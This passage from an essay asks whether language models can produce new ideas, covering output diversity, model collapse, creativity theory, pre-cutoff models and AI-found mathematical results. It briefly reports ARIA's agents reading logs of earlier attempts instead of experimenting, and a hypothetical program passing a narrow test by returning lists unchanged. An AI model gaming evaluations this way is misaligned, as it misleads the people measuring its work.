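Models can often still produce the rare ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after its remedy, which is to ask a model for five answers together with their probabilities. A model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee may give the same one every time, but it has to produce others when asked for five at once. The table gives average variety scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

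| | One answer at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

People who compared pairs of the texts also found the third method's results the most varied. The researchers estimate that the method recovers about two thirds of the base model's variety, but most of the gain comes from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly reports that the method does about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

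Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were good.

These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who say that changing how a model is used cannot by itself undo the loss. But their evidence comes from switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which restored no variety and made many answers worse. They did not test asking for several answers. The findings are compatible if training makes most ideas rare without deleting them, so that a suitable request can still bring some of them out.

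Alombert's claim that the calculation "systematically" eliminates singular expressions is therefore too strong. But most people ask for one answer in ordinary words, and they won't ask for more unless they suspect that something is missing. The company that designs the product could show them several different answers without being asked, which supports Alombert's view that much depends on how companies design these systems.

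### When people write with a model

A model's tendencies affect a culture only if people adopt them. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser ran the best-known experiment on whether they do in 2024. They asked nearly 300 people to write a very short story. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Six hundred other people rated the stories without knowing how the writers had worked.

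Stories by writers who could get five ideas from GPT-4 scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But stories by people who could use GPT-4 were about a tenth more similar to one another than stories by people working alone. Each writer had a reason to use the model, but the stories as a group became less varied when they all did.

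The control group got no ideas from anyone, so the experiment shows what happens when many people draw on one source, but not whether a language model is worse than other sources. Writers who all consulted the same book of plots might also have converged. Comparing sources would require another group that got its ideas from one inventive person.

Later studies mostly agree. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model trained on feedback, but not when they used a base model. This supports the view that training on feedback is what makes writing more alike. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions an experiment closer to Stiegler's fear of lost knowledge, in which people who had brainstormed with ChatGPT later had fewer and more similar ideas when they worked without it.

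At least one experiment found the opposite effect. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ChatGPT's. When participants saw many AI examples, their ideas became more varied as a group, but not better individually. They saw ChatGPT's suggestions alongside other people's and had to add an idea of their own, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers could build a story on what the model gave them. How people encounter a model's output may therefore matter as much as how varied the output is.

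### AI and the range of science

The largest study of a whole field of culture, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million scientific papers had used AI. Its classifications agreed fairly well with experts', scoring 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

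According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. But AI use is associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. The researchers think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

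This supports Alombert less than it first appears to. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, so for most of that period "AI" cannot mean ChatGPT. Software that classifies images of galaxies makes some questions much easier to answer than others, and scientists who need publications choose those questions. It doesn't push astronomers towards probable sentences. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools, which would explain part of the adopters' success. The contraction is also modest, at less than 5 per cent, though it could grow.

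The finding better fits the weak form of Stiegler's claim, that the way institutions organise calculation pushes out other kinds of thinking. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, some of the same researchers blame "local incentives" and call for AI systems tuned to surprise. Their call resembles Alombert's hope that other choices would give other results.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to combine existing knowledge in more unusual ways and to study newer objects, especially when scientists adapt AI to their own field. This finding is compatible with the earlier result because it concerns individual papers, while the earlier result concerns the range of a whole literature. Suppose fifty laboratories study fifty different proteins, and all of them switch to the only ten for which a new program works well. Each laboratory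 may publish an unusual combination by applying a method that nobody has tried on its protein before, while nobody publishes on the other forty proteins anymore.

### Models trained on generated text

Alombert's prediction that uniformity will produce more uniformity resembles what computer scientists call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the procedure. Rare material disappeared first, and later models made more and more mistakes. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

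Sampling alone explains why rare expressions disappear first. Suppose an expression occurs once, on average, in a body of text of a given size. If a model generates a new body of the same size with exactly the right probabilities, the expression will be missing about 37 per cent of the time, however large the body is. When it is missing, a model trained only on the new text cannot learn it. An expression that occurs a thousand times on average will almost certainly appear. For this process, then, Alombert is right that rare expressions are most at risk.

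But Shumailov's main procedure throws away the original text after the first round, which no company has to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this matters. They analysed a simple statistical model that learns from noisy data. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error after n rounds is n times as large as after the first. If each generation adds its data to everything before, the error after n rounds is the first error multiplied by

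1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.65. They found a similar contrast when they trained language models on short stories. Shumailov's group had also seen much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

The remaining debate is partly about how to define model collapse. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and others counted eight definitions and argued that the most catastrophic ones assume conditions unlike those in the industry. Using a milder definition, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of generated text can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. So keeping the real data prevents an endless decline, but not every loss of quality.

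Generated text can improve a model if it is varied enough. *Verbalized Sampling* describes another experiment, in which GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems, a second model solved them, and the results were used to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. When GPT-4.1 wrote the problems in response to ordinary requests, the small model's average score on three tests fell from 40.7 to 34.5. When GPT-4.1 wrote several problems at once with their probabilities, the score rose to 45.5.

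None of this fully answers Alombert's worry about renewal. Training a model on an archive of text from before 2022 preserves the expressions people used then, but new expressions have to come from people who are writing now. If those people increasingly write what a model suggests, keeping the archive won't provide that renewal. Schaeffer and colleagues had difficulty finding human answers for their survey, which suggests that researchers already struggle to separate human writing from model output.

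### Go players and new combinations

The game of Go provides evidence that machines can make people less predictable. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and programs far stronger than any person soon became available to everyone. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to judge the quality of each. Quality had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after these programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were absent from all earlier recorded games, and these new moves were more likely to be good than before.

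So a calculating machine doesn't have to leave its users with fewer new ideas. But Go differs from writing. Later versions of AlphaGo learned by playing against themselves, so they did not depend on records of human games. A Go program can also estimate whether a strange move helps to win, but there is no comparable test for a strange metaphor. And a professional may study with a program but has to play without it, whereas someone who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT has not had to write it unaided.

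Novelty in Shin's sense also differs from variety. If a program discovers a better opening and every professional adopts it, the first games with it are new, but professionals may soon play more alike than before. Researchers could check this by counting how many different openings professionals use each year in the same records.

Ghafouri gives a general reason why uniformity might help people find new ideas. Specialists develop vocabularies that outsiders can't follow, so ideas that would work well together stay apart. Language models summarise every field in much the same plain style, which reduces variety within each field but makes its knowledge easier to combine with that of other fields. An ecologist who would never have read a paper on telephone networks could ask a model how engineers handle congestion and apply the answer to the paths of migrating birds.

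Ghafouri presents this as a theory, without new data, and says it holds only for people who question and rework the model's output. He thinks habit makes this less likely, because a polished first draft discourages people from looking further. Research he cites also raises a difficulty for the theory. It shows that breakthroughs tend to combine mostly conventional knowledge with a few unusual elements. A standard summary is likely to leave those elements out, so it may bring two fields together without the detail that would have made the combination worthwhile. A model that could also supply the unusual elements on request would suit his argument better.

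### One text, one model and a whole culture

Alombert's claim fails for a single text. Sampling rarely yields the most probable sequence, and a writer who gives a model an unusual beginning can get an unusual continuation. Her claim is mostly right for a single model answering the same request many times, at least after the usual further training. But her explanation needs changing, because the base model, before this training, also works by probability and its output is much more varied. The narrowing comes mainly from the examples and rewards chosen for the further training, and from the choice to return one answer where several would do.

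This correction makes her two positions easier to reconcile. Since the narrowing comes from choices, another owner could choose differently, for example by training on answers from many sources or by showing a reader three interpretations of a poem instead of one. But public ownership alone would not be enough, because a public broadcaster that trained its model on the ratings of a few hundred people might end up with the same answers as everyone else.

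The evidence about whole cultures is mixed. Experiments show that when people take ideas from the same model, their ideas often become more alike, but most of these experiments involve tasks lasting less than an hour. The study of science covers decades but mostly concerns other kinds of AI. Nobody has followed communities of writers for several years and compared those who use language models with those who don't. The effect could also depend on how many people use a model. A model with a hundred ideas about time might give more choice to a writer who would have thought of only three alone. But if a million writers consulted it, they would share those hundred ideas, when they might have thought of thousands between them without it.

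## What would count as a bifurcation, and whether it can be tested

A bifurcation, in Stiegler's sense, is a departure that opens a new course. Variety alone is not enough, because a culture could have a thousand metaphors for time while everyone went on thinking about time as before. To judge whether a machine has produced a bifurcation, we need to choose a standard before looking at the cases. Otherwise critics can dismiss any success as mere calculation, and enthusiasts can present any odd output as a breakthrough.

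### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote about computers and creativity, gave the most widely used classification. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the person or new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is being creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

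Boden describes three ways of having such ideas. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. They can also explore a "conceptual space", her term for a style of thinking that a group shares, such as the limerick or a branch of chemistry. For example, a street artist might discover that her usual way of sketching can catch the hint of a smile. Boden compares this to turning down a small road that was on the map all along. Finally, people can transform the space so that they can think what was unthinkable before. Mathematicians did this in the 1820s when they worked out a geometry without Euclid's rule about parallel lines.

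Stiegler's bifurcation is closest to Boden's transformation, but Boden classifies an idea by its relation to earlier thinking, while Stiegler was also interested in what people do afterwards. In 1956 the owner of an American trucking company had 58 lorry bodies lifted onto a ship. He had combined two familiar things, yet container shipping later emptied the old docks of London and New York. The residents who closed their town centre to cars changed what they wanted, and they didn't need an unthinkable thought either, since other towns had already done it.

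In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) holds that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, and she thinks machines can transform a space. Programs that imitate evolution do this by making random changes to their own rules and keeping the best results. But she says that making the changes is easy, while stating our values clearly enough for a program to choose among the results is hard. In the art programs she describes, a person picks the most pleasing image in each generation. In a program that looks for leaks in oil pipelines, the programmer can write down what counts as success. Neither program revises the standard by which someone judges it, and Stiegler's argument reserves that kind of revision for reason.

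### Novel and yet learnable

A more mathematical definition comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for a given observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen the first t outputs and tries to predict output number T. Let E(t, T) be her average error. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after it, there is a later output T′ with

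E(t, T′) > E(t, T)

and it is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E(t′, T) < E(t, T)

In words, harder surprises are always on the way, but studying more of the past always helps her to predict what comes next.

A source that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end fails the first condition, because she soon predicts it perfectly. A fair die also fails it. Once she knows that each face has a probability of one sixth, every throw leaves her with 2.6 bits of uncertainty, so the thousandth throw is no harder to predict than the tenth. The second condition rules out a case where someone keeps replacing the die with another, loaded in some arbitrary way. She may go on being surprised, but nothing she learned about the old dice helps her predict the next one. According to Hughes and colleagues, a sequence of Wikipedia articles of increasing difficulty can meet both conditions until the reader's memory is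 full.

Stiegler needs a similar distinction, because he prized the improbable and a random string of letters is also improbable. He required that peers examine and accept a new category, which provides this distinction because they would find nothing in noise to accept. Their acceptance plays roughly the same role as learnability in the definition.

Open-endedness is not the same as bifurcation. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go program, as open-ended for human players because its successive versions kept finding ways to beat people who had studied the earlier ones, but every version had the same goal of winning at Go. The definition also requires the observer to fix her measure of error beforehand. If she measured only journey times, she would miss what else changed when the residents closed their town centre. A single revolutionary idea with nothing after it would not qualify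 as open-ended either, because the definition applies to a continuing series.

The group does agree with Stiegler about data. They doubt that training on ever larger datasets will produce open-endedness, and they think a system would have to create, refute and refine its own explanations against evidence. They think engineers can build such a system.

### Recognising a departure afterwards

Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists took them up in 1900, sixteen years after his death. Physics has had similar delays. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the supposed medium for light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein did not publish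 his alternative until 1905.

General relativity also took time to test. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains that the theory accounted for a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had known that number for decades. Physicists wanted a prediction of something unknown, and in 1919 observers of an eclipse tested one by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight.

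A machine's idea from this year might therefore turn out to be a bifurcation or lead nowhere, whatever people think of it now. The same method can also produce both outcomes. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Nobody could have told which guess was right by examining his reasoning.

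When an idea appears, people can judge whether it was already in the records and whether it changes the terms of a problem. They can tell only later whether it opens a lasting course. A verdict on machines today has to treat these questions separately.

### What could refute the thesis

If choosing means breaking with automatism, as Stiegler put it, no machine can choose. Even a machine that produced a theory as important as relativity every year would then not count against his thesis, and the thesis would give no reason to expect machines to fail at anything.

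To make a claim about the world, a defender of Stiegler has to say what would count against it. Boden's idea of transformation, the requirement of learnability and Stiegler's interest in consequences suggest three conditions:

- The idea was in neither the records the machine learned from nor the instructions people gave it.
- It changes the question, the variables or the measure of success, as Galileo's treatment of friction did, instead of only giving a better answer.
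- Other people can learn it, and they work or live differently because of it.

An output that met all three conditions would refute the strong claim that no calculation can produce a bifurcation. A new proof of an old conjecture would usually meet the first condition and might meet the third, but it would meet the second only if it changed how mathematicians frame their problems. People could still disagree about how fully an output meets the conditions, because no idea is wholly absent from earlier records. Even general relativity used a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the 1850s.

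A defender can reply that the machine has still only printed words. On this view, noesis includes taking up an idea and living by it, often for years and with little evidence. Ian Leslie gives supporting examples in his newsletter *The Ruffian*. Kepler had a Neoplatonic belief that the Sun was central, Faraday expected the forces of a God-made world to be one, and Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole. These convictions led them to look for explanations they couldn't have spotted in the data.

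But convictions of this kind also mislead. Kepler spent years fitting the planets' orbits to a nest of five regular solids, and Einstein devoted most of his last three decades to a unified theory that never worked. Leslie himself compares such convictions to search heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding where to look, which a programmer can give to a machine.

The originator of an idea doesn't always live by it, either. Max Planck introduced quanta of energy in 1900 to make a formula work, then tried for years to reconcile them with the older physics, while Einstein and others took them seriously. If having the idea required living by it, Planck's part in quantum physics would hardly count. Mendel's case shows that other people can take up an idea after its originator is dead. Stiegler thought that knowledge passes between people through artefacts, so he has little reason to demand that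 the same person have an idea and live by it.

The reply does draw attention to persistence, which the agents lacked when Kirgis and colleagues set them open research questions.

### The test proposed by Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to test the first two conditions. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He proposed this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and researchers trace the idea to an article about him in *Time* the year before. His reasons are close to Stiegler's. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that AI would have to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve an equation or a conjecture, though unlike Stiegler he expects that it will.

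A machine that passed would produce an idea that was new to the machine but not, in Boden's terms, new in history. It would not change the direction of physics, because physicists already have the theory. But the result would still refute the claim that such an idea cannot be calculated from the records.

Hassabis's colleague Tom Zahavy predicts that language models will fail. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) divides reasoning into deduction (deriving consequences from rules), induction (finding rules in many cases) and abduction (inventing an explanation). He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* argues that this is because models learn from prediction errors, and before 1915 Newton's physics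 made almost none. An optimiser would have kept Vulcan, the undiscovered planet proposed to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift who could not tell acceleration from gravity.

Besides making prediction errors, Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with special relativity, published in 1905. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system that looked for conflicts between published theories could have found this one without any new measurement. Zahavy also limits his claim to language models and proposes that systems able to simulate the physical world might make the jump, so even if he is right, Stiegler's claim about all calculation doesn't follow.

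The cut-off date also matters, because Einstein published the equivalence of acceleration and gravity in 1907 and returned to it in 1911. If a model were trained on everything up to the end of 1911, its training data would already contain the idea that Zahavy treats as decisive. The model would still have to find the curved space-time and the equations, but a fair test of the jump would need an earlier cut-off.

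### Models that stop at a given year

Several groups have built such models, though not always for this purpose. Economists made series of yearly models such as ChronoGPT, with cut-offs from 1999 to 2024, so that a model tested on old financial forecasts could not have been trained on the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a model trained on Polish text from before 1918. A team of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. The largest model compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) is talkie, whose training text stops at the end of 1930.

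Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM and asked it and the other models about 1,744 historical events. In the table, the lower figure in each range includes only answers with both the right year and correct details. The higher figure includes all answers with correct details, regardless of the year.

| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
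| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6–13.5% | 0–0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt at the test so far. Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, describes how he trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. The model mostly failed. Its best answer was on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, where it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

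That sounds like Einstein's light quanta, but physicists had written similar things before 1900. In 1897 George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and Newton had thought of light as particles. A reader who knows about photons will pick this one sentence out of many failures. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about the lift, supplying the step that Zahavy thinks a machine cannot take.

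In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or Turing's machines of 1936, but the talkie team has published no such attempt. They did test whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs after seeing a few examples. The models solved only very simple problems. In the best case, a model was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Boden would call that exploring a space that the examples had already defined.

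The models are too weak for these failures to show much about whether calculation can open a new course. TypewriterLM scored 28 per cent on a set of harder school science questions, where guessing would score about 25. A person educated only on its training text would not have found general relativity either, because the text is in English, while Einstein and Planck published mainly in German, and Royal Society papers make up only 0.13 per cent of it.

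### How later knowledge gets in

A success would be hard to interpret for a different reason, since the training data may include text written after the cutoff date. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Library catalogues also contain wrong dates. Despite a filter, talkie has produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list Franklin Roosevelt's laws. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one of them about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the catalogue dates by the year of their first volume.

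Their low leakage figures are less reassuring than they look, because a model can fail to recall events that its training text covered. TypewriterLM gave a full answer on only 6.2 per cent of the earlier events, and on about one of the 1,168 later ones. If it recalls leaked events no better than earlier ones, that one correct answer suggests that its training text covered around sixteen of the later events. A single leaked article on relativity could spoil Hassabis's test, and a more capable model would make better use of it.

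Later knowledge can also enter when developers train a model to answer questions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the cut-off to this second stage too. The makers of talkie used a modern model, Claude, to judge its answers, and they admit that this shaped its behaviour. GPT-1900, which appears to be Hla's model, learned from answers that modern models had written freely. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers that used words from a historical source or a short list of common words.

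Even in a perfectly clean test, examiners would compare the model's answer with the theory physicists actually arrived at, so a model that developed the physics of 1911 in some other fruitful direction would fail. Examiners could reduce the effect of hindsight by fixing the number of attempts beforehand, making the model choose its best idea, and having physicists judge that idea mixed in with rejected theories from the period.

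### Tests without a historical cut-off

Other researchers avoid old texts. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, although a model that has read the solution may still recognise the puzzle. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Science and Technology Daily, the model produced a different law for each planetary system, all of them wrong. It learned regularities without finding what they had in common. This is some evidence for Zahavy's view, but it concerns only one way of training.

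ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, puts agents into simulated worlds whose rules are not in any book. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. Once ARIA's researchers close such gaps, agents can no longer get the rules from existing records. But the researchers wrote the rules and decided what counts as finding them, so an agent that succeeds has explored a space they defined.

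Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it cannot yet know about, to see whether it starts to ask the right questions. This would let researchers use the strongest current models, which no historical archive is large enough to train. They would have to record the model's questions before the discovery became public, and choose a discovery that changed its field. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this with their two unpublished papers, but neither paper is comparable to relativity.

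## New results produced by trained models

Unsolved problems are in one way a cleaner test than a historical cut-off, because an answer nobody has written down can't leak into the training data. Since 2023, systems built on language models have solved a growing number of these problems, mostly in mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. These results are evidence against the claim that calculation only repeats its data. They are weaker evidence that a machine can pose a new question, since people chose most of the problems.

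### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In the card game Set, every card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three versions, so there are 3⁴ = 81 cards. Three cards make a "set" if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. Mathematicians call a layout with no set in it a cap set. The largest cap set in the game has 20 cards, and mathematicians ask how large one can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the size of the largest cap set.

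Someone who uses only two of the three versions of each feature can lay out 2⁸ = 256 cards. Three cards can then never be all different on anything, so no three separate cards make a set. It is better to pair every card of the largest layout for six features, which has 112, with every card of the largest for two, which has 4. That gives 448. Mathematicians had got as far as 496 when Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported a layout of 512. They found it with FunSearch, a system that never asks its language model for a layout directly. It works in a loop:

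1. The researchers write a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. They leave open the function that gives each card its priority.
2. The language model receives some of the best priority functions so far and writes a new one.
3. An evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the cards in the finished layout.
4. The system stores functions that work, together with their scores, and favours the high scorers when it puts together the next request.

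FunSearch tried about a million functions. Feeding the best ones back makes such a search feasible. Suppose a good function needs ten improvements, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning up in a given attempt. The chance of getting all ten at once is 1 in 10³⁰, but a system that keeps every improvement needs only about 10,000 attempts on average.

An ordinary computer can check the result almost instantly. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them, so the computer only has to confirm that none of the 130,816 pairs in a layout of 512 cards has its completing card in the layout.

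Google DeepMind (2023) described FunSearch's results as the first discoveries made in open mathematical problems using language models. People supplied the problem, the scoring method and most of the program. The researchers also read a program from a related search and noticed that it treated certain features as interchangeable. They restricted the next search to layouts with this symmetry and got a better estimate of how fast cap sets grow as features are added.

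AlphaEvolve, which the same company introduced in 2025, can rewrite whole programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up calculations on encrypted data, and describes a similar loop with an added safeguard. To prevent descendants of one early success from crowding out everything else, the system can keep several populations of programs apart or keep the best program of each length. Stiegler had asked for computing that takes the need for diversity into account, and engineers built some diversity into this system because it improves the search.

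One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by writing out the algebra. AlphaEvolve's makers also tried it on more than fifty open problems. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

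*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the user typically supplying the measure of fitness. Writing that measure can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If someone asks for a fast sorting program but tests it only on lists that are already in order, she may get a program that returns every list unchanged. The machine's bad answer then prompts her to revise the measure herself, so that it specifies more exactly what she wants.

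### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The search was useful but produced no new results.

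In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had proposed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the proof was 18 pages long. Others later translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that version ran to 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to include a full proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

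OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Scientific American reports that experts who read the work think two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI also admitted that it had tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized it for not saying how many. Ten successes in twelve attempts would be far more impressive than ten in ten thousand.

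Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, dealt with this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose the 68 problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his site. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Its answer had to be a proof or disproof in Lean.

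Four of the five models solved nothing. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, numbers 74 and 126. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
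| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Even if each success is counted at the highest price, the successes cost less than $5,500 in total, so more than 97 per cent of the money went on failures. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. It made 172 attempts on other problems in the set and solved none of them.

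These solutions are good evidence of novelty, because no proof was known in August 2026 and Lean checked the proofs mechanically. People still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the problem Erdős posed, and Bloom reviewed the statements that a model had translated for the benchmark. He also estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

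Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 initially unsolved problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth under these equations or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the speed can become infinite in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. The official wording of the problem allows such a force. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

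About 10,000 agents running on a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof. OpenAI's staff launched them after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it. When about a hundred agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other prize problems to this one and showed them that solution. They also used Codex to collect each group's best insights for later prompts. The agents had a proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, and Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

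Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists had been simulating possible blow-ups on computers and then proving that the errors were small enough. Martínez-Zoroa used a different method in his 2021 dissertation. He and Córdoba stacked infinitely many smooth solutions so that their sum became infinite at one point. The force driving each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not. The agents found a way to make the combined force smooth.

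Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. His judgement fits Stiegler's argument fairly well, because a doctoral student made the break with the usual method and the agents finished what he had started. But very few human proofs would count as new thought if building on a colleague's idea disqualified them. Two leading specialists had the student's idea and had not finished the work, so the agents must have added something substantial.

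Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had meanwhile been working on closely related problems with the help of several AI models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force only after hearing of their work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying that they had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but concedes that it cannot rule this out. It also says that the two proofs differ significantly.

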